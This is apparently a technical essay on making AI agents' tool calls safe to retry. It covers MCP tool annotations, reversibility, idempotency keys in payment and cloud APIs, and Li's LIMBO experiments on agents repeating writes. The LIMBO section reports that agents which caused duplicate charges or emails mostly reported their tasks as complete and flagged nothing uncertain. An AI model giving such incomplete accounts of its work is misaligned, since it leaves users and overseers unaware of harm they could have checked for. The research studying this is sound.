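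Commutativity also affects how an action can be undone. Suppose an agent lowers the shop's stock count from 50 to 49, and then another customer's purchase lowers it to 48. Adding 1 undoes the agent's change and gives 49. Writing back the remembered 50 would also erase the other sale from the count. Restoring a remembered value is safe only if nobody else has changed it in the meantime, and an agent usually can't be sure of that without help from the service.

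A provider cannot always declare commutativity for one tool alone, because whether two operations commute depends on both of them and often on the state. Withdrawals of $60 and $30 from an account with $100 leave $10 in either order. If the account holds $80 and forbids overdrafts, only the first withdrawal succeeds, so the final balance depends on the order. Determinism matters when an agent undoes an action and then repeats it. For example, a hotel room that the agent cancels and rebooks may have a different price.

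### Mechanism and consequence

A provider can classify its tools by what a call does to stored data or by how it affects people. MCP's distinction between destructive and additive updates is of the first kind. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), a vendor's release note, shows the practical appeal of this approach. Every action in StackOne's catalogue has a field for its effects, such as read or write, and the company derives the MCP labels for all its tools from that field.

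Kovalenko and Redchych draw the line by consequence in EffectWorld, a simulated environment for training and testing small language models. They borrow the idea from compilers, some of which track what each piece of code may read or change. Every tool in EffectWorld has one of four effect types:

- **Pure** tools compute an answer from their arguments alone, such as the date of "next Friday". An agent doesn't need one if it already knows the answer.
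- **Read** tools look at the state without changing it. An agent should not repeat a read unless a write has come in between.
- **Write** tools make a change that someone can correct later. The agent should first read whatever it is about to change.
- **Destructive** tools make a change that no one can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. The agent must propose the action and wait for the user's confirmation.

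A separate flag records whether the tool is idempotent, and another field lists the resources it reads and writes. Both approaches have a label called "destructive", but they classify many ordinary actions differently. The middle column below follows the MCP schema literally, and the last column gives the types in EffectWorld.

| Action | By mechanism | By consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Move a calendar event | Destructive (overwrites the old time) | Write |
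| Change a delivery address | Destructive (overwrites the old address) | Write |
| Delete a calendar event | Destructive | Destructive |
| Add an item to a cart | Additive | Write |
| Send an email | Additive | Destructive |
| Place and pay for an order | Additive | Destructive |
| Request a refund | Additive | Destructive |

The consequence column is closer to what a user would want to approve, but the mechanism column is easier to fill in correctly, because a provider can read the mechanism off the code and two engineers reading the same code should usually agree. Classifying by consequence requires the provider to know what happens beyond its own system. EffectWorld classifies creating a calendar event as a write, which is reasonable for a private calendar. If the calendar emails the guests, the same tool affects other people and arguably belongs with the destructive ones. Kovalenko and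 Redchych built both the tools and the labels, so their environment provides no evidence of how accurately unrelated companies would classify their own tools.

Treating refunds as destructive complicates recovery. An agent cleaning up after a failed sale must ask before it refunds the customer, even though the refund is the remedy. That seems right for a surprise refund of $2,400 but tiresome for a routine one, which a business could approve in advance. The type also puts a charge and an email in one class, although a charge can be compensated by a refund and an email can only be followed by a correction. It helps a client decide whether to ask for confirmation, but not what to do if the task fails halfway.

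### A reversibleHint and a fuller declaration

Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations* describes a March 2026 discussion in which participants proposed adding a reversibleHint to MCP. It would distinguish effects that a user can undo, such as moving a file to the trash, from those that nobody can, such as permanent deletion. The hint would be independent of destructiveHint, so a tool could be both destructive and reversible. The schema for MCP's July 2026 revision doesn't include it, and none of the five formal proposals in the project's March post is specifically about reversibility.

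The hint would let a client act differently, which is the project's first test for a new label. The client could skip a confirmation for the trash, show an "undo" button after the call, or put irreversible steps last in a plan. In the shop's case, that would mean sending the email only after the payment and the order are in place. Another test is whether a label needs trust to be useful. A warning that an effect is irreversible is useful from any server, because a false one leads only to an unnecessary question. A claim that an effect is reversible is useful only from a trusted server, since a client would rely on it to ask fewer questions.

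A single true-or-false hint would still leave the provider of the charging tool without a good option. Setting it to true because refunds exist might lead a client to charge cards without asking, while setting it to false would not tell the client that refunds are possible. A more useful declaration would contain the inverse operation, its deadline, its cost and any effects that remain afterward. The table gives these details for the examples above. The payment rows follow Stripe's documentation, and the order and file rows are invented.

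| Effect | Inverse operation | Deadline | Cost | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised payment | Cancel the payment | Capture | None | A cancelled payment in the records |
| Captured payment | Refund | Any limit the payment company sets | The original processing fee | Usually a credit on the statement, sometimes an email |
| Shipping order | Cancel the order | Dispatch of the parcel | None | A cancelled order in the shop's records |
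| File in the trash | restore_file | 30 days | None | None |
| Confirmation email | None; a correction is possible | None | A second message | The first message |

Trofimov and Novikov would also have declarations state what the inverse operation requires and what counts as its success. For example, Stripe creates a refund object at once, but the refund can still fail weeks later, so an agent that treats the creation of the object as the return of the money may close the case too early. Trofimov and Novikov also want declarations to separate established properties from assumed or unknown ones. A payment company can state its own fee, but a third party that wraps the company's interface may have copied the fee from a web page last year, and a client should be able to see the difference.

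Some of this information fits better in the result of a call than in the tool's definition. The definition of trash_file can include the 30-day rule, and the result can include the exact time at which the file will disappear. A deadline that depends on an event is harder to declare. When the shop's agent creates the order, nobody knows when the parcel will leave the warehouse, so the declaration would have to point to a second tool that reports whether the order has shipped. The parcel could still leave between the check and the cancellation, so the cancelling tool has to reject late requests and clearly report that it did so.

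## Idempotent operations and idempotency keys

Refunding a duplicate charge takes days and can cost the shop its processing fee, so it is better to avoid charging the customer twice. When the $240 charge times out, the simplest way to finish the sale is to send the charge again, which is safe if the charging tool is idempotent.

### What the definition covers

A call is idempotent if repeating it with the same arguments, any number of times, leaves the service in the same state as the first call did. Formally, *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*) for every starting state *s*, where *f*(*s*) is the state after one call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) once illustrated the idea with a dog. Washing the dog is idempotent because it always ends up clean, but feeding it is not, because it gets fat.

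Several other properties sound similar. A read-only call leaves the state as it was, so *f*(*s*) = *s*, and every read-only call is therefore idempotent. A call is deterministic if the same state and arguments always produce the same result. What the service answers is a separate matter, since the equation concerns only the state. These invented operations show how the properties come apart:

| Operation | Read-only | Idempotent | Deterministic | Same answer on a repeat |
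|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order's total | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Suggest a random product | yes | yes | no | usually not |
| Delete order 17, or answer "not found" if it is gone | no | yes | yes | no |
| Give a passenger who has no seat a random free one, and report the passenger's seat | no | yes | no | yes |
| Add $1 to a price and answer "done" | no | no | yes | yes |

Repeated deletions confuse people because the response changes even though, as REST API Tutorial points out, the state stays the same. A service normally answers the first HTTP DELETE with code 200 or 204 and later ones with 404, "not found". An agent that repeats a deletion after a timeout and gets "not found" has probably succeeded. Repeating the price increase is misleading in the opposite way, because the agent sees "done" both times while the price goes up by $2 in total.

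According to MDN's *Idempotent*, the HTTP definition concerns the effect the client intends, so an operation can be idempotent even if the server logs every repeat. The equation assumes that nothing happens between the two calls. If a colleague changes a price after the agent sets it, repeating the agent's call overwrites the colleague's change.

### Why creating something is the hard case

All of HTTP's safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT and DELETE. POST and PATCH, which makes a partial change, are not guaranteed to be. Under the HTTP standard, as summarised in ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, clients should not automatically repeat a non-idempotent request unless they know that repeating it is harmless or can detect that the original never took effect. Proxies, which relay requests, must never repeat one automatically. A proxy that judges requests by method alone therefore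 must not repeat any MCP tool call, since all of them use POST.

With PUT, the client chooses the address of the new item, for example "store this as order 1042", so a repeat writes to the same place. With POST, the client asks the service to add an order and the service picks the number, so a repeat may create order 1043. The service can't solve this by merging identical requests, because two $240 charges to the same card a minute apart could be a retry or a second purchase. Only the caller knows which, so the caller has to mark its retries.

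### The key protocol, step by step

An idempotency key is that mark. For the shop's charge, the protocol runs as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the client generates a key and saves it.
2. The client sends the charge with the key attached.
3. The service checks whether it has seen the key. If it hasn't, it records the key, charges the card and saves its response.
4. If no reply arrives, the client sends the same request with the same key.
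5. The service recognises the key, skips the charge and answers from what it saved.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* puts the key in an HTTP header named Idempotency-Key. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, which covers its rented virtual machines, uses a "client token", and Google's *Request identification*, a design rule for its own interfaces, uses a field named request_id. In each case the caller supplies the key, because it has to exist before the first request is sent. Stripe and Google recommend a UUID, a 128-bit identifier that can be generated at random, so two callers are very unlikely to choose the same one. Stripe also advises against putting personal data, such as an email address, in the key.

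The table follows the charge through API v1, the older version of Stripe's interface. The client has given its first attempt the key K.

| What became of the first attempt | What the client sends next | Stripe's response | What the customer has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached Stripe | Same request, key K | Result of a new charge | $240 |
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | Same request, key K | The saved result | $240 |
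| It is still running | Same request, key K | A conflict error; the client can try again | $240, if the first attempt succeeds |
| It ended in an internal failure, code 500 | Same request, key K | The saved code 500 | $0 or $240 |
| It succeeded | Key K, but $250 | An error, because the parameters differ | $240 |
| It succeeded | Same request, new key | Result of a second charge | $480 |
| It succeeded | Same request, key K, after Stripe has deleted its record of K | Result of a second charge | $480 |

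With the key, a client that has timed out doesn't need to know whether the charge or only the reply was lost, because sending the same request again is right in both cases. If the original request is stuck in a queue and the repeat gets through first, the service carries out the repeat and uses the key to recognize the original as a duplicate when it arrives.

The service has to record the idempotency key and the effect together. If it charged a card and crashed before recording the key, a repeated request would charge the card again.

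A conflict error after a timeout shows that the first attempt arrived and is still in progress. Stripe doesn't save conflict errors, or errors from requests that fail its initial checks, under K, so the client can use K again.

### What a repeat returns

The saved 500 in the table is awkward to handle. Developers using Stripe have to treat a 500 as indeterminate, and under API v1 every repeat with K returns the same 500, so retrying doesn't show whether the payment went through. Repeating the request with K is harmless, but sending it with a new key could create a second payment. The agent should look up the payment instead.

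Services differ in how they handle requests repeated after a failure. In its newer API v2, Stripe responds to a repeated request by trying to complete any failed or half-finished work, then returns an updated response or an error explaining why the work can't succeed. AWS recommends repeating EC2 requests after any 500-range error. Lead Bank's API may retry a failed operation, depending on the error. An agent can't assume that one service's rule about failures applies to another service, or even to another version of the same one.

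If the original request succeeded, the provider has to decide whether a repeat should return the original result or the current state. Suppose the agent charges the customer $240 and then crashes. An employee refunds the charge, and the restarted agent repeats it with the same key, K. Under Stripe's API v1, the agent gets the original success message and may ship goods whose payment has been refunded.

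AWS's general guidance, *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, favours this kind of exact replay even if the state has since changed. EC2, however, may include newer information in a repeat response, such as its progress in creating a machine. Google prefers the original response but lets a service return the current state if it hasn't kept the old data. An article by the AWS engineer Malcolm Featonby, announced in AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2021), describes a repeat response that means the same as the first but may be worded differently, according to a passage saved on the annotation site Hypothesis. Under any of these policies, a replayed success is good evidence that the charge happened, but only weak evidence that it hasn't since been reversed.

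### Changed arguments

A conventional program retries a request by resending the same stored bytes. A language model writes each tool call anew, so a retry may change "blue jacket, size M" to "Blue jacket (M)" in the payment description. Stripe compares the retry's parameters with those of the original request and returns an error if they differ. EC2 returns an IdempotentParameterMismatch error in the same situation.

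*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a proposed internet standard, describes how a service can make this comparison. The service computes a fingerprint from either the whole content of the request or selected fields. If the fingerprint covers the whole content, the service would reject the request with the reworded description. If it covers only the customer, amount and currency, the service would return the saved charge, which is presumably what the shop wants, but it would also miss a change in any field left out of the fingerprint.

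A mismatch error is good for the customer, but the agent may mishandle it. The MCP specification encourages models to correct their arguments and retry after a tool error, and a model could try to fix this one by asking for a new key. The customer would then pay $480. The error should prompt the agent to look up the first charge, since a mismatch means that the service has already seen K.

A key can also apply to a smaller area than the caller expects. EC2 tokens work only within one region, or within one zone of a region. If an agent requests a machine in zone us-east-1a, gets no response and tries us-east-1b with the same token, AWS may start a machine in each zone, and the customer pays for both.

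### One key for each intended purchase

Many providers generate keys so that programmers don't have to. Under Google's *Automatically populate fields in the request message*, an API can have its client libraries (the ready-made code that programs use to call it) fill in request_id. The libraries must reuse the same value when they retry. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes a library that retries with a key, waiting longer each time and varying the wait slightly at random so that many clients don't retry at once. If a caller doesn't supply a token for the EC2 operation that starts machines, AWS uses a random one.

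These automatic keys cover only the library's own retries. If the library gives up and the model calls the charging tool again, the library treats the call as a new request and generates a new key. The customer can pay twice even though every request carried a valid key. Each purchase therefore needs a single key for all attempts. The shop could generate it when the customer checks out, store it in the order record and have the client attach it to every attempt, whichever component makes it.

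An order number is a risky idempotency key because outsiders may be able to guess it. Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker could use a guessable key to fetch the response saved for another client. They recommend that services look up each key together with something only the service knows about the caller.

### Expiry

Services keep keys for a limited time. Stripe may delete a v1 key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours, and the billing company Chargebee keeps them for 30 minutes. Google's design rule allows "any reasonable timeframe".

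These periods suit a program that retries within seconds. An agent may wait much longer, for instance if it asks for approval on Friday evening and somebody answers on Monday. A delayed original request can also cause a second charge. Suppose a service stores keys for 30 minutes. The client repeats a stuck request after one minute, and the repeat succeeds. If the original then arrives two hours later, the longest delay Li simulates, the service no longer has the key on record and charges the card again. Once a key may have expired, the agent needs to check for an existing charge before it retries, but that check can't prevent a duplicate caused by a delayed original, which arrives after the retry.

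### A standard still in draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been working on a common HTTP header for idempotency keys since at least July 2021, when *I-D Action* (IETF, 2021) announced the working group's first version. The seventh revision, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), expired in April 2026. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin published the eighth on 22 October 2026. It is still a working-group draft, valid until 25 April 2027 unless another version replaces it.

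Under the proposal by Jena and colleagues, a service would have to publish its rules for idempotency keys, including any expiry. It should return 400 when a required key is missing, 422 when a key is reused with different content, and 409 when a request is repeated while the original is still running. Google recommends making the key optional, so a request that omits it runs without protection against duplicates, and the caller gets no warning. Requiring the key is safer for an agent because the 400 error tells it that the key is missing.

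The IETF draft lists nine implementations of the header, including those of Stripe and the payment company Adyen, and ten services that do the same thing another way, such as PayPal with its PayPal-Request-Id. The IETF has not verified the list. The variety matters because a service that doesn't recognise the header may ignore a client's key and charge the card again on each retry. The draft cautions that a general client can't assume a service will honour a key unless it knows this in advance.

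Without an idempotency key, somebody has to choose between the risk of repeating an operation and the risk of never completing it. In its documentation for programs that resume after an interruption, AWS recommends rerunning a step if it calls a service that accepts a key. For charging a card without a key, it recommends attempting the step at most once, with retries switched off. This avoids a double charge but sometimes leaves the sale unpaid, and after a timeout somebody still has to check whether the charge went through.

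### Declaring the property to software

A sentence in a manual helps a programmer, but a program needs the declaration in a form it can read. Smithy, an interface description language from AWS, provides one. Engineers describe a service's operations in it, and generators turn the description into client code. Labels called traits state how each operation behaves. An invented charging operation might look like this:

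```
operation CreateCharge {
    input := {
        @required
        amount: Integer
        card: String
        @idempotencyToken
        clientToken: String
    }
}
```

According to Smithy's *Behavior traits*, the idempotencyToken trait marks the field that holds the key. If a request includes a value in that field, the service must not execute the request twice within a period it defines. Generated client code may fill in the field when the caller leaves it empty.

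Two other traits, readonly and idempotent, describe operations that need no key, and a fourth, retryable, marks errors after which a client may try again. Clients should treat an operation without any of the first three traits as unsafe to repeat, unless the error shows otherwise, as code 429 (too many requests) does. By default, MCP also treats tools as unsafe to repeat.

The token trait affects the generated code because it gives the software a field to fill. *Behavior Traits*, a page on the Ruby code generator, shows code that supplies a random key for the token field, whereas the idempotent and readonly traits don't affect the code.

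### What MCP lacks

MCP's idempotentHint resembles Smithy's idempotent trait, but MCP has no equivalent of Smithy's idempotencyToken. A provider can declare that a call is safe to repeat, but MCP has no standard field for the key that would make a payment safe to repeat.

MarlzRana (2026) tried to fill this gap on 24 March with *wip*, a sketch of a change to one of MCP's software libraries that adds an optional idempotencyKey to every tool call. The sketch came out of discussions in MCP's financial services working group. In the accompanying *MCP Idempotency Demo*, the client generates a UUID as the key and, when a call times out, resends it with the same key.

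A maintainer closed the change the same day, because a library can't add fields that the specification doesn't have. Earlier discussions had postponed idempotency keys and assigned them to the group responsible for MCP message transport, and nobody had yet filed a formal proposal. Idempotency keys don't appear in the July 2026 revision's list of changes, or in the ten entries from SEP-2549 to SEP-3415 in the MCP project's index of proposals. The latest of those ten entries dates from 5 October 2026.

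Providers can build something equivalent into their own tools. The tool can take a key as an argument, but the model then has to copy the same value into any retry, perhaps many steps later. The server can instead derive the key from the other arguments. This works if they include an order number, but if the key is made only from the customer and the amount, the server would mistake a second purchase of the same amount for a retry.

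The July revision of Model Context Protocol suggests a third approach. Servers that need to keep information between calls should now issue a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. One tool could create an empty payment and return its handle, and another could use that handle to charge the payment. If the first reply were lost, the only result would be an unused payment record. If the second were lost, the agent could repeat the charge with the same handle, provided the server doesn't charge the same payment twice. If the server wraps another company's interface, it should also forward the key or handle to that company, because a different copy of the server may receive the retry.

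### Calls sent again under a new number

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol makes this gap more pressing because it removes a client's ability to reconnect after a broken response stream and ask for the messages it missed. A broken stream now loses the request in progress, and clients "MUST" issue it again as a new request with a new request ID.

Suppose the connection breaks just after the MCP server has charged the $240. The server then receives a new request for the same charge, with a request ID that doesn't link it to the first. The entry in the list of changes makes no exception for tools with side effects. It could be read as specifying only how to retry, leaving the client free not to. That reading seems more sensible and would let a client choose not to retry a charge whose idempotentHint is false, but a client that follows the sentence literally will send the charge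 twice.

On 20 May 2026, two months before the revision, the NSA criticised the protocol on this point, writing in its guide that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The protocol leaves it to JSON-RPC, the underlying message format, and to any message queue in use. Responsibility then falls to client developers, who may implement it badly or overlook it. JSON-RPC helps little, because its request ID serves to match a response to its request.

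The NSA also recommends that messages carry expiry times and metadata to protect against replay, the repeated delivery of an old message by accident or by an attacker. This would stop an exact copy of the charge request, but not a request that the client deliberately issued again with a new ID and timestamp. An idempotency key can catch the reissued request because it identifies the purchase rather than the individual message.

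### Calls that stop to ask the user

Retries have also become part of normal operation in MCP. A server sometimes needs something from the user halfway through a call, such as a confirmation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the exchange for a charge works like this:

1. The client calls the charging tool with request ID 1.
2. The server answers that it needs input, with the question "Charge $240 to this card?" and, optionally, a piece of text called requestState. The first request is now over.
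3. The client asks the user and sends the original call again with request ID 2, the user's answer and an exact copy of requestState.
4. The server charges the card and returns the result.

TinyFish's commentary on the change, *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, sums it up as "The resume is a retry." The tool may repeat anything it did before asking. If the charging tool reserved a jacket before asking for confirmation, the second call could reserve another one. A careful provider therefore puts all side effects after the last question.

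The specification does address duplicate effects here. It recommends that a server put the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request into requestState, protect the text against tampering, and check all of it when the client sends it back. It also warns that these checks don't guarantee that a client uses the text only once, so a server that needs single use, such as for a one-time redemption, must enforce it itself.

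The warning applies to the shop. If the connection breaks after step 3, the client sends the call a third time with the same answer and the same requestState. The user, the request and the expiry time all pass the server's checks, so the server charges the card again unless it has kept a record of the first charge. Because the client has to return requestState unchanged, the server can put an idempotency key in it and pass that key to Stripe, so every repeat of the confirmed call uses the same key. This fails only if the client starts over from step 1, because the server then issues a new requestState with a new key.

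### Status endpoints and tasks

An agent that doesn't know whether a request succeeded can also check a status endpoint, an operation that reports what happened to an earlier request. The shop's tool for looking up a charge is an example. If the charge never ran, looking it up changes nothing, whereas repeating the request with the same key charges the card. If the customer has since cancelled, the agent should therefore look up the charge.

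An agent can find the exact charge if the caller chose an identifier beforehand and the service stored it with the charge. Otherwise the agent has to compare amounts and times and may find the wrong charge. While the request could still be in transit, a missing record is only weak evidence that the charge failed. A status may also be provisional. EC2, for instance, typically responds to a request before the work is complete.

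MCP's version of a status endpoint is the task. A server can answer a call with a handle for a piece of work, and the client then polls with tasks/get until the work is finished. The July revision moved tasks out of the core protocol into an official extension, and servers may now return a handle even if the client didn't ask for one in that request. For a charge that takes a minute, a task shortens the dangerous period considerably, because the client gets its handle early and can poll again if a later poll fails.

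However, the handle arrives in the server's reply, which can get lost. The client then has no handle and doesn't know whether a task exists. It can't ask for a list of tasks, because the revision removed the tasks/list request. An idempotency key on the initial call would solve this, since the server could answer a repeated call with the existing task's handle.

Support for tasks is also optional. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), clients and servers negotiate each extension through the capabilities they announce. A task can report only information the MCP server has. If the server belongs to a third party and its request to the payment company has timed out, polling the task will not reveal whether the customer has paid.

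## Experiments on repeated writes by AI agents

An idempotency key prevents a second charge only if the service accepts keys and the agent sends the same key both times. In 2026 several researchers measured how often AI agents repeat a write that has already taken effect, and what prevents it. Li ran the largest of these experiments, which used nine models and 25,930 simulated tasks. Li found that whether duplicates are best prevented in the model, in the client or in the tool's interface depends on what happened to the request.

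### The LIMBO test environment

Li's environment, LIMBO, gives an agent twelve types of routine business tasks. One is to bill two or three customers and notify the finance team. Another is to refund a duplicate charge without touching the original. The longest needs about ten writes across five services. Each task description ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. Besides calling the services, the agent can advance a simulated clock, ask an on-call operator for help, and file a final report that lists any operations it is unsure about.

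The six services differ in whether they accept a key and in how an agent can check on an earlier write.

| Service | Writes | Accepts a key | How the agent can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Publish a post | On one of four platforms | List of posts, which lags by three minutes on one platform and doesn't exist on another |
| Billing | Charge a card, refund a charge | For charges; refunds are idempotent anyway | Up-to-date list of charges |
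| Tickets | Create a ticket, comment, change its status | No | Up-to-date list of recent tickets; a search that lags by two minutes |
| Mail | Send an email | No | Search of sent mail, which lags by two minutes |
| Database | Insert one row or several, update a row | No | Up-to-date query |
| Deployment | Start a software release | No | Up-to-date list of releases |

In each test run, LIMBO applies one of twelve faults to a chosen write, or none as a control. Only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key, and Li suspects that many real interfaces support keys even less often.

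| What the agent sees | What happened to the write |
|---|---|
| A timeout (four faults) | It never ran; it ran and the reply got lost; it runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it; it runs after a delay of between 40 seconds and two hours |
| Code 500 (two faults) | It never ran; it ran |
| A timeout on a batch of rows | The first half ran |
| An ordinary confirmation | It ran twice |
| An explicit refusal, such as "too many requests" (four faults) | It never ran |

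The four timeouts in the first row look identical to the agent. Li compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the write had taken effect, and confirmed that nothing in the response revealed this. The agents' first action after the timeout matched in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% of pairs with identical setups.

A program, not a language model, grades each run against a hidden ledger of every effect that took place. It counts how many times each required effect happened, including any the agent later undid, and how many instances remain at the end. A task succeeds if enough instances remain and the agent has damaged nothing else. It counts as an exactly-once success only if no effect ever happened too often. An agent that charges a customer twice and refunds one charge therefore succeeds at the task but does not get an exactly-once success.

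Li tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra, along with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The averages for "frontier" models cover six of these, excluding MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. The main experiment consisted of 7,484 runs with a simple client. The other runs varied the client, interface, wording and rules for recovering from errors.

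### Why checking first can fail

A careful agent that gets a timeout checks whether the write took effect and repeats it only if it finds nothing. This works if the first request either has already run or never will. But if the shop's payment company doesn't accept idempotency keys and the $240 charge is just slow, the agent may find nothing and charge the customer twice.

| Seconds after the first request | Request lost | Request delayed, no key | Request delayed, both attempts carry key K |
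|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout |
| 35 | Agent lists charges and finds none | Agent lists charges and finds none | Agent lists charges and finds none |
| 40 | Agent charges again; customer has paid $240 | Agent charges again; customer has paid $240 | Agent charges again; customer has paid $240 |
| 90 | Nothing happens | First request runs; customer has paid $480 | First request arrives, and the service recognises K; customer has paid $240 |

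At second 40, the agent has seen exactly the same things in all three columns. Li's first proposition generalises the first two. A write without a key times out at time *t*₀. In one world the request never runs, and in the other it runs at *t*₀ + δ. Suppose an agent follows some rule that depends only on what it has observed, and that in the first world the rule always completes the task within a time *T*. The proof then has three steps:

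1. In the first world only a repeat can complete the task, so the agent must send one by *t*₀ + *T*.
2. If δ is long enough, every check the agent makes before then gives the same result in both worlds. The agent therefore sends the repeat in the second world too.
3. The original request runs at *t*₀ + δ, and the write has happened twice.

"Long enough" means longer than *T* + λ, where λ is the time a new effect takes to appear in the service's records. If an agent always finishes within ten minutes and the mail search lags by two minutes, any delay over twelve minutes guarantees a second email.

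An agent can avoid this result by not always completing the task, for example by handing the uncertain write to a person. It can also wait, if the service promises that no request stays in flight longer than some limit Δ. The agent then checks at *t*₀ + Δ + λ, or seven minutes after the timeout if Δ is five minutes and λ is two. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in a simulated planner for recovering from failures. The planner keeps the limit separate from the accuracy of a service's status query, because a query can report the current number of charges correctly while an older request is still in flight.

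The second proposition is that an agent causes exactly one effect if it repeats a request with the same key until it receives a confirmation. This holds if the service acts on each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Every copy of the request, including the delayed original, carries the same key, so at most one copy takes effect. The service sends a confirmation only after a copy has run, so at least one does.

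Whether an idempotency key prevents duplicate writes depends on when the service records the key. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated a service that compares a new key only with those of completed requests. If a repeat arrives while the original is pending, the service finds no match and carries out the repeat. It then completes the original without checking again, so the same key produces two effects. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the key as soon as the first request arrives.

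### Duplicates by type of fault

The next table gives the share of LIMBO runs in which an agent caused a duplicate. The last two columns cover four models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash) before and after Li changed the interface to accept a key for every non-idempotent write.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Four models, original interface | Four models, keys on every write |
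|---|---|---|---|
| Write ran, reply got lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Write ran, service returned code 500 | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| Write ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| Write ran twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

Frontier models rarely caused duplicates after a lost reply because they almost always checked before repeating the write. The two weaker models in Li's averages, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, caused duplicates in 18% of these cases and in 47% of those with a misleading code 500. Agents completed 99% of the tasks in which the write had never run and needed repeating, so excessive caution doesn't explain the frontier models' low rate.

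The same check failed when the original request went through late. Some agents waited before repeating the write, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose records lag, and they counted the lag from the error. If an email request times out after 30 seconds and the documented lag is two minutes, an agent that waits two minutes after the error searches the sent mail at second 150. The email went out at second 90 but appears in the search only at second 210, so the agent sends another. The duplicate rate for the six frontier models ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one run that Li printed, Astra couldn't find its post in the platform's list and asked the operator instead of posting again.

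When the network delivered a request twice, eight of the nine models had duplicate writes in 74% or 75% of cases. The rates were similar because the agent saw an ordinary confirmation and couldn't tell that the request had been delivered twice. Only an idempotency key on the first attempt helps in this situation. The remaining quarter of cases presumably involved writes that carried a key or were idempotent.

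Frontier models duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check than when they had a check that misses pending requests. They duplicated 13% of the affected writes when the service offered no list or search, 28% with an up-to-date check and 31% with a lagging one. Without a check, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. LIMBO's operator sees the true state and answers after 15 simulated minutes, well after a 90-second delay has ended. A real employee reading the same list of posts as the agent might also have missed the pending request.

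### The model, the client and the interface

Li used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to duplicates, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. For faults that an immediate check can resolve (a lost reply, a misleading 500 error or a half-finished batch), the AI model accounted for 53% of the explained variance and the interface for 30%. For late and doubled requests, the interface accounted for 81% and the AI model for 8%. The type of fault accounted for most of the rest.

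These percentages are shares of only what the regression explains, and they depend on which models and services Li included. In another experiment with only strong models, the model's share on resolvable faults fell to 39% and the interface's rose to 42%. Li split the faults into two groups after registering the analysis plan. The planned analysis pooled all the faults and attributed 36% to the interface, 9% to the model and 56% to the type of fault.

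The experiment with keys on every write is better evidence of the interface's effect, because Li changed nothing else. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with faults, although keys were optional. Agents repeated a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats produced a duplicate. The duplicates came from repeats of requests first sent without a key (68% of 56 such repeats) and from two repeats in which the agent changed the key, for example by adding "retry1" to the end.

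The choice of client had little effect on the duplicate rate. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI, three programs that let a model work from the command line, had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for Li's simple client. Li had expected the client to explain at least 10% of the variance, but it explained at most 3%.

A client can do harm, however, if it retries without telling the model. Many software libraries repeat failed requests automatically, and Li imitated them with a client that retried timeouts, server errors and "too many requests" refusals up to three times. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. When the reply to a write without an idempotency key was lost, the client's retry created a duplicate before the model could check anything.

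Li also built a "guard" that attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks before any repeat, and blocks repeats that it cannot check. It raised exactly-once success for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%, but on late requests it raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates from 50% to 71%. GPT-6 Sol was told that the guard would check before a retry. It then asked the operator in only 3% of cases instead of 12%, and relied on a check that could not detect the pending request.

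Having the client wait before checking works if the delay is short and known. With a fixed 90-second delay, a two-minute wait produced exactly-once success in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait did so in only 84%, and the average task took 50 simulated minutes. Keys combined with the guard reached 94% in a minute and a half.

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. Some of these reports were unavoidable because the agent could not have noticed that a request had been doubled. But when the agent had repeated a write after a timeout, it could have mentioned the risk of a duplicate, and a person reading the report would have known to check for one.

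### Instructions and tool descriptions

LIMBO's prompts end by asking that every action happen exactly once, which made agents more careful. When Li removed this sentence for six models, the duplicate rate on faults that a check can resolve rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%. Ordinary requests rarely include such a sentence, so LIMBO's main figures probably understate how often agents duplicate actions.

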